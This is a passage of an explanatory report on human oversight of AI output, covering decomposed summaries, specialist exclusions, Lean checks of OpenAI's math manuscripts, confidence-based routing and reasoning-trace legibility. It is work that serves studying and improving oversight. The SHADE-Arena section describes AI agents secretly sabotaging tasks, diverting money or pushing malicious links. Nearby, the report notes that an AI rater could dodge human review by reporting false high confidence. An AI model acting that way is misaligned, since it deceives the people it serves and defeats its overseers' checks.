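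More training on the later stages did not fix this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on all stages. Wu and colleagues suggest that the accumulated errors made the later stages harder to train on.

The GPT-3 models they used could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Current models can take in an entire novel, so they no longer need to split it to fit. But the pieces still help a reviewer who hasn't read the novel check the final summary. A reviewer who doubts a fact can trace it back through the earlier summaries to the passage it came from.

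### When a specialist can only rule an answer out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but an expert may still be able to rule out an answer. For example, a cardiologist may be certain that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from this kind of partial knowledge.

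Each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and each answer falls in a different specialist's field. For every question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that person's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones because the pick was random.

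Consider only the questions that received a "no", and let *A* be the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it cannot have chosen the excluded answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that this was the excluded one is 1/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which the model chose the excluded answer, *e*, should therefore be about (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Rearranging this gives

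*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*e*.

Yin and colleagues give an equivalent formula based on how often the model avoided the excluded answer.

Suppose there are five possible answers, and the model chose the excluded one on 50 of 1,000 questions. Then *e* is 5%, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of (*A* + *K* − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. In this example, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. It would be about 1.3 points if the organisers knew the correct answer to all 1,000 questions. Matching that precision with exclusions alone would take 4,750 questions.

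In practice, the organisers would also receive some "yes" answers. With five options, they would get about 250 for every 1,000 "no" answers. Those 250 alone would give a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly smaller than the error from the 1,000 "no" answers. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates and give more weight to the more precise one. In this example, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 1.9 points.

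The method estimates accuracy over many questions and is much less useful for judging a single answer. In the example, the specialists' exclusions exposed only 50 of the model's roughly 200 errors, so doctors treating the other 150 or so patients would have no warning that the model's answer was wrong.

Yin and colleagues tested their formulas mainly on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. No specialists took part, and the researchers instead generated the exclusions from existing answer keys, which let them compare each estimate with the model's score on the full test. The table shows the average of three runs, with the typical standard error of a run in brackets.

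| Test | Estimate from 300 correct answers | Estimate from 300 exclusions | Score on the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 78.3% (±2.4) | 77.0% (±8.0) | 78.0% |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical licensing questions) | 92.9% (±1.5) | 92.7% (±2.7) | 92.7% |
| GPQA (120 of each instead of 300) | 64.2% (±4.4) | 59.2% (±9.4) | 59.5% |

The estimates from exclusions were close on average but varied much more. The method did worst on a task with 16 options, identifying a company's industry from its financial report. The model's estimated accuracy was 19% based on correct answers and 11% based on exclusions, and the second estimate had a standard error of more than 16 points. With 16 options, the formula multiplies any chance error in *e* by 15. If a model's accuracy is 20%, it would take 71 exclusions to estimate it as precisely as one correct answer does.

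The researchers also used estimated accuracy to guide two programs that search for better ways to organise AI models into a workflow. The resulting workflows beat human-designed ones on GPQA, a mathematics test and a task of sorting medical abstracts. This suggests that exclusions contain enough information to guide development. But the researchers tried two versions of this signal for each program and reported whichever did better, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it otherwise would.

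This method depends on picking the specialist at random. People allowed to exclude whichever answer they are surest is wrong will tend to exclude implausible answers, which the model also rarely chooses. If the model in the example still makes 200 errors but the exclusions match only 10 of them, its estimated accuracy rises from 80% to 96%. If the organisers instead send each case to the specialist whose field looks most relevant, as a hospital normally would, the exclusions will often fall on tempting wrong answers. The estimate falls to 60% if they match 100 of the 200 errors.

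Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. Suppose the organisers ask 1,250 questions and in 250 cases happen to pick the specialist responsible for the correct answer. If those specialists wrongly say "no" 10% of the time, they exclude 25 correct answers, and a model with 80% accuracy will have chosen about 20 of them. The formula treats these 20 as model errors, so the estimate drops to about 73%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. They point to existing statistical methods for some of these problems but did not test whether those methods would work with real specialists.

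### What a program can check in a proof

Mathematics is the clearest case of using a program to check an output. A person or an AI system can write definitions, a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and earlier results. It applies the same rules to every step, so the length of a proof no longer matters much.

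The program cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant to prove. A formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean because some familiar symbols are defined differently. For natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem may also begin with conditions that nothing can meet, such as requiring a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, and Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion from them. Or the proof may assume a published theorem without proving it, in which case it shows only that the result holds if that theorem does.

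A person therefore has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses express the original problem. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the problem and Lean.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, shows another way the formal and written versions can differ. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports the company's statement that an unreleased model took 88 hours to find the solution, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification. OpenAI published the result in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the following month a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written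 paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Even if both are right, readers cannot rely on the Lean proof as a check on the paper's argument.

### Checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. An OpenAI release two months earlier was much easier to check. It contained ten results, each with a Lean proof, in 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

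Accounts differ on how many of the October results have Lean proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say 42% have a complete proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code, which would be 34% of 372. They may be counting different things, but on either figure most results had no complete formal check when OpenAI released them. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had confirmed, as of 10 October, that the formal statements matched the original problems.

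*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one of the three contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator thezvi (2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. Lean would normally catch a sign error.

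Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts would mean an error rate of 0.4% only if someone had checked them all. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, and the reported checks come mostly from individual mathematicians reading in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the result is relevant, because a correct proof may answer a question that doesn't matter to anyone.

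Other mathematicians have struggled to read the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in an article that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which reports both accounts, adds that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI also published the failed attempts, reviewers could learn how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof.

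A random sample would estimate the error rate better than waiting for people to find mistakes. If specialists checked 50 results drawn at random and found no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below 6%. It would make sense to sample whole families of manuscripts rather than single ones, because the withdrawals showed that one mistake can spread to related papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have let mathematicians start checking the formal statements while OpenAI continued to formalise the rest.

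Outsiders also need access to the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, but withheld its 1,147 pages while five physicists decided what to do with them. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, outside mathematicians can't check any part of it.

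### Tasks that do not divide

Splitting a task works when people can judge each part without knowing much about the others, and when the whole is correct if every part is correct. Most written work meets these conditions only partly. Proofs in Lean meet both, because each step has a fixed meaning and the rules for combining steps are exact.

Sometimes a part is unclear without its context, as with the request for the heroine's hand. Wu and colleagues also give the example of a mystery novel, where an early detail may not seem important until the end. A summary of the early chapter would reasonably leave it out, and the later stages could not recover it. A theme can also build up from small details. A character's resentment may be central to the book but show only in glances and short replies, each of which may be too minor for its chapter's summary.

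Problems can also arise from how parts interact. Two drugs may each be safe for a patient but dangerous together, so two specialists who each approve one may both be right about their own drug and still miss the danger. Yin and colleagues' method has a related limit because it assumes that exactly one of the listed answers is correct. A patient with two diseases that affect each other doesn't fit this format. They suggest that some open-ended tasks can be made to fit, such as finding a software fault by asking each component's engineers whether the fault is in their component. But if the fault lies in how two components work together, every engineer could truthfully answer "no".

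An organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors that appear only when several parts are considered together, such as two sections of a report that define the same term differently. Before relying on a procedure that divides the work, it can plant some of these errors alongside errors within single parts. If reviewers catch the errors within single parts but miss the others, at least one person needs to read the whole output.

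## Deciding which items people review and what help they see

People can review only a fraction of what an AI system produces, so someone has to decide which items they see. One method, confidence-based routing (also called hybridization), accepts the AI's rating when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and sends the other items to people. AI triage in breast screening divides scans in a similar way.

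For routing to work, people need to be more accurate than the AI only on the items they receive. The effect on accuracy is:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI accuracy on that share)

Suppose an AI rates 100 items and gets 85 right, but only 10 of the 20 it is least confident about. If people rate those 20 instead and get 14 right, the total rises to 85 − 10 + 14 = 89, even if the same people would have scored only 75 on the full set. If they get 8 right, the total falls to 83, and it would have been better to keep the AI's ratings.

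### A fact-checking study in which routing helped

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that gave that verdict became its confidence.

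The AI's ratings were right 87.7% of the time. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, who rated the sentences without AI help and were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the people who rated each sentence (5.5 on average) was right 80.6% of the time. The appendix gives 84.7% for this majority vote, but both figures are below the AI's.

Jain and colleagues then sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. These made up 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the majority vote on 71.3%, so the combined accuracy was:

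87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

This is a statistically significant gain of about 30 sentences. But the AI made roughly 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the AI was more confident, which nobody reviewed, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new data. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on one exact threshold.

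### Ten ways to present an item

Reviewers might do better on these uncertain sentences if they could see some of the AI's work. But that work could also mislead them, because the AI was wrong on about two in five of the sentences. Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, along with warnings that the information could be misleading.

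The table shows how each kind of help affected accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with no help. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What reviewers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
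| Verdict on the sentence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts (a short debate) | No clear change | No clear change |

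Search results with selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence, were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. An automatic check confirmed that the quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Reviewers who didn't see the AI's conclusion had to reach their own. Search results alone contained much of the same information, but reviewers had to find the relevant passages themselves, and some may have ignored the results.

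Also showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdicts made them rely on it too much. They scored 86% on sentences the AI got right, but their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they scored only about 45% on sentences it got wrong. The loss on those sentences almost cancelled the gain on the others.

That balance depends on how often the AI is right, so help that works well on all items may work badly on the ones that routing selects. If reviewers reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, seeing its full reasoning and verdicts would raise their accuracy from about 70% to 82%. That is a much larger improvement than on the 280 sentences, but still below the 90% they would get by accepting all of the AI's verdicts. In the actual experiments, too, people with AI help did not beat the AI over the whole set of sentences, but they did after routing.

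The case for showing evidence alone is weaker than it may look from the table. Its overall advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the nine comparisons with the unaided group. Evidence alone was significantly better than only two other kinds of help, debate and the verdict with confidence. Jain and colleagues also sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but did not check whether the quotations were misleading.

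Reviewers took longer per sentence with every kind of AI help than without it, and longest with search results alone.

### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

Each group in that comparison was too small for a reliable majority vote, so the researchers ran the evidence condition again with 264 people. Individually, they were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Using those votes in the routing system raised its total accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

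This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence. The 89.3% came from people in the first wave of the study, while the later experiment was open to anyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher score.

A third wave allowed a fairer comparison because it tested people with and without help at about the same time. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The routing system scored 90.3% with unaided majority votes and 90.5% with evidence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Routing therefore still improved accuracy, but evidence now added almost no benefit.

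One likely reason is that the raters had learned to find good evidence themselves. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual practised raters scored 74.1% without help, about the same as less practised ones had scored with evidence (73.3%). But they had not learned when to distrust the AI. When they saw its quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together, their accuracy fell significantly, to 70.0%.

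Paying people extra for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a separate test, reviewers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unaided reviewers did somewhat better on sentences the AI had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

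An organisation that adopts an assistant because it helped new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have some experience, because the help may have become useless or harmful.

### A broader test that found almost no gain

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a much wider range of work. They used 1,586 items from eight existing datasets, including web-search questions, long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. Rishub Jain, who co-led the Google DeepMind study, also directed this one.

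GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also recruited 420 people online, and at least three of them answered each item. They could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely entirely on AI, so they were "unaided" only in the sense that the study gave them no help.

The researchers used 40% of the items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then tested the result on the other 952. This avoids the main weakness of the fact-checking study. On the test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, and the best routing method was right 69.3% of the time. The 0.4-point gain over GPT-5-mini amounts to four items, three web-search questions and one science question, according to Xu and colleagues' results by task.

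People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. A perfect routing system would have sent people exactly those items and scored about 78%. The actual system accepted the AI's answer on at least 93% of items and found very few of the items where people would have helped.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items people should review, partly because low confidence may show that the AI is likely to be wrong but doesn't show that people are likely to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-mini got 19.3% right and people got 12.5%. If an AI had correctly reported low confidence on these questions, people would have received questions that they usually couldn't answer either.

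On the deception tasks, confidence did not even show when the AI was likely to be wrong. An AI that is right on 80 of 100 items and assigns 80% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 20 items to send to people. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. All the confidence measures that Xu and colleagues tried on 306 deception transcripts scored about 0.5. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

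In the SHADE-Arena dataset, an AI agent does a routine job and may also carry out a harmful hidden task. GPT-5-mini judged only 59.4% of these transcripts correctly, but its confidence stayed high. This is a serious problem for oversight, because deception is one of the things people most want reviewers to catch. Routing items by confidence also gives the AI some control over what people see, since an AI rater could deliberately keep an item from human review by reporting high confidence.

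People and the AI made different mistakes on the deception tasks. In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden aim, people noticed attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed suspicious links. People also got 12 web-search questions right that the AI got wrong, and all 12 could be answered with a single lookup, such as finding Catherine Deneuve's oldest film as a producer. Xu and colleagues suggest using features like these, instead of confidence, to decide which items people review. They found the patterns by reading small numbers of items after the experiment, so the patterns still need testing on new data.

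Some of the deception labels are also doubtful. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as non-deceptive if the agent finished its ordinary job but did not complete the hidden task. An agent that tried and failed to sabotage something could therefore be labelled non-deceptive, and a reviewer who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong.

### Top-2 suggestions and subtask delegation

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the items in each dataset where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence. In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, the model split a question into smaller ones and answered them, and people had to give their own answers to any where the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

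The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 test items, using majority votes for people. The deception row combines three datasets.

| Task | Items | People, no help | People with top-2 | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search questions | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
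| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Top-2 assistance raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. After majority voting, the gain was only four items. Most of the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average people did no worse on these items than they had without help. This is a milder problem than the sharp drop that verdicts and reasoning caused in the fact-checking study.

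The suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. On long stories, they gave people something specific to look for in the text. On tedious puzzles, some people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working out the answer. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Subtask delegation did well on web-search questions that required several facts, because people could look up each one separately. It matched the AI's score on the long stories, which isn't surprising, since the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam came from only two questions.

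On the deception tasks, delegation got every item wrong, although guessing "suspicious" or "not suspicious" would have got about half right. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks concerned spreadsheet columns and payment checks. In both cases, the subtasks left out the question reviewers were supposed to answer, which was whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The researchers suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

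Delegation also failed on graduate-level science, where people scored 6 out of 12 without it and 1 out of 12 with it. Most of these questions required considering several technical constraints at once. On some, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to people, and got the final answer wrong.

These comparisons involve very few items, and the main result is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues calculated from the effects found in the fact-checking study that they needed 1,500 items to detect a similar gain from routing. Their final test used 952, and the gain they observed was much smaller. They estimate that they had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

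All the participants were lay people, and experts might have added much more on the science questions. The researchers also used only one AI model, which may have seen some of these public questions during training.

### What differs between the two studies

The routing formula shows most of the difference between the two studies. In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI by 10.8 points on the 14.6% of items where the AI was least confident. In the broader study, people's majority vote was 2.5 points less accurate than the AI on the 122 low-confidence items, which made up 12.8% of the test. Sending all of those items to people would have lowered total accuracy by about 0.3 points.

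The tasks are one likely cause, since lay people can check many facts online but not the answer to an organic chemistry problem. GPT-5-mini also led people by 19 points overall, while Google DeepMind's AI rater led by only 7. The first study collected more human ratings per item too, which makes a majority vote more reliable.

The results agree better where the tasks were similar. On web-search questions, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% in Xu and colleagues' study, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found when people had no AI help. Xu and colleagues' gain was only three questions out of 180, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, routing seems more promising for fact-checking than for the other tasks in the study.

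Before deciding to route items by confidence, an organisation should collect reference answers for a sample of its own items and compare people's accuracy with the AI's at each confidence level. The people should have the same training, time and assistance as they would in practice. Unless they are more accurate than the AI at some level, routing by confidence will not raise accuracy.

This comparison needs a fairly large sample. Suppose only one of the two, the person or the AI, is right on a third of low-confidence items. With 100 low-confidence items, the measured difference in their accuracy would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With 400, it would be about 6. The organisation should also choose its threshold on one part of the sample and measure the gain on another.

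People also need to check a random selection of the items that the AI rated confidently. In the fact-checking study, about 8% of the ratings that the system accepted without review were wrong, and these accounted for more than half of the AI's errors. Giving reviewers more help would not have caught these errors, because reviewers never saw them. Random checks also make it harder for an AI rater to avoid scrutiny by reporting high confidence.

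### What other experiments on people and AI have found

Most research on this question gives people the AI's advice on every item and lets them make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments with this or a related design, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores so that researchers can compare studies with different scales.

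People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI with 69%. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds in images with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the idea behind routing, which is to give people the items on which they are stronger. But only three of the experiments in the analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance.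 Their average result was positive but not statistically significant, so the analysis offers little direct evidence about routing.

Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. An October 2026 update by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), includes far more studies. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The earlier experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI, so finding the same pattern again suggests that it isn't limited to them.

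Explanations may work better when people can learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each item. People who saw AI explanations without this feedback did worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the data were also compatible with no effect.

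None of those studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about them might explain the difference. Reviewers of very advanced systems could get feedback only on practice items with reference answers, but this feedback might still teach them which kinds of AI explanation to distrust.

### Asking for an answer first

Recording reviewers' answers before they see the AI's helps test a procedure and may also limit over-reliance in everyday use. In a typical version, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction and explanation, then predict and rate their confidence again.

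Comparing each reviewer's answers before and after they see the AI's advice shows how they used it. Suppose a reviewer starts with the right answer on 40 items where the AI is wrong, and switches to the AI's answer on 12 of them. Those 12 errors are due to over-reliance. If the reviewer also starts with the wrong answer on 60 items where the AI is right, and keeps it on 20, those 20 errors are due to under-reliance.

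The evidence is mixed on whether people make better decisions when they commit to an answer before seeing AI help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which interfaces that withheld information, or required an answer first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. That research used one-off decisions, not long conversations. In a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three interventions of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

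*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If checking is just as hard, reviewers have little reason to do it, and asking them for their own answer first doesn't make it easier. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main study gave their own estimates before they saw GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its wrong answers after researching them.

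Committing first also takes time, and a reviewer who knows nothing about the subject may only be able to guess. It makes most sense for the items routed to people, where their independent judgment matters most. The first answers are also a continuing record of how accurate people are without help. If reference answers later become available, the organisation can use that record to check whether people still beat the AI on those items.

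## Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A reviewer who cannot judge an answer directly may hope to judge the reasoning instead, but in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts accepted more of its mistakes.

A reviewer needs to check separately whether a person can follow a trace, whether its steps are valid, and whether it produced the answer. Researchers use "legibility" for how easily a person can follow and check a trace, and "faithfulness" for how well it reflects what produced the answer.

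Suppose a customer asks an AI model what 45 posters will cost at £2 each plus a £30 set-up charge, and attaches an order form on which someone has already written £120. The model writes: "45 posters at £2 each cost £90. Adding the £30 set-up charge gives £120." Anyone can follow this, and both steps are valid. But perhaps the model would have given whatever figure was on the form and then written steps to match. If so, the trace is unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording.

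Suppose the model writes: "45 posters at £2 each cost £80. Adding the £40 set-up charge gives £120." This reasoning is just as easy to follow and ends with the right answer, but both steps are wrong. It could still be faithful, if the model actually reached £120 by making two mistakes that cancelled out.

### Which traces people find clear

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about which events overlapped in time. Each person saw five questions, each with a set of facts, an answer and a trace. The 100 people were divided into four groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of trace:

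- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developer makes its full traces available
- summaries of those traces, in under 100 words, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

| Rating | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Program-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" (out of 5, higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
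| Consistent with the facts given (out of 5, higher is better) | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The researchers tested for significance only between the raw and program-written traces, which differed significantly on every rating. They also trained four smaller models on each kind of trace. Three were most accurate after training on the raw traces, which people had found hardest to read. Traces that are good for training models may therefore be poor explanations for people.

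Nobody in this study had to find a mistake, so the ratings show only which traces seemed clear. A summary may even seem clearer because it leaves out the step where the model went wrong. This matters because products such as ChatGPT often summarise or hide the model's intermediate steps (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026, *When the Chain Breaks*).

### What makes long traces hard to check

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who examined a sample trace that contained errors. Some began with the model's plan, others went straight to key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. They also lost track when the model revised an earlier step, because they could no longer tell which premises a conclusion depended on. They checked individual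 claims with web searches and their own knowledge.

The researchers then built a tool, ReasonDiag, that marks suspected errors. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and uses an AI model to work out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks facts by searching the web. It checks logical steps by translating the sentences into formulas and passing them to Z3, a program that can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The display shows suspected errors in red, with lines to the later steps that depend on them.

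On 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors that human annotators labelled, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a reviewer checking a trace with 20 errors would see about 52 flags, 16 of them real errors and 36 false alarms. The tool would miss the other four errors. The designers accepted the false alarms to miss fewer errors. The tool flags a factual claim when the sources it finds conflict or when it finds none, and it flags a logical step that relies on any unstated assumption. GPT-5, given a standard prompt to judge each sentence, caught fewer errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms (43% of its flags were correct).

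Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. One of them, a mathematics student, traced a wrong answer back through a 97-step calculation to the place where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit. However, no comparison group read the traces as plain text, and the rating doesn't measure how many errors people found.

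*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did include plain text as a comparison. Its system uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. It shows a summary of each phase, either in blocks or along a timeline, and readers can open a phase to see the original text. Eighteen people each used the blocks, the timeline and the plain text, with a different problem for each format: a short sum, a question about dates in a history passage, and a logic puzzle.

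People described the model's strategy better when its reasoning was laid out as blocks or a timeline (a median score of 1.5 out of 2 for each, against 1 for plain text). They also reported less effort with both layouts, although only the difference between blocks and plain text was significant. But they were no better at judging whether the model's answer was correct (17 of the 18 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with blocks and 16 with the timeline), and their times did not differ significantly. The problems were easy enough that plain-text readers had almost no room to improve, so this study can't show whether the layouts would help with harder ones.

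### An experiment that counted errors caught

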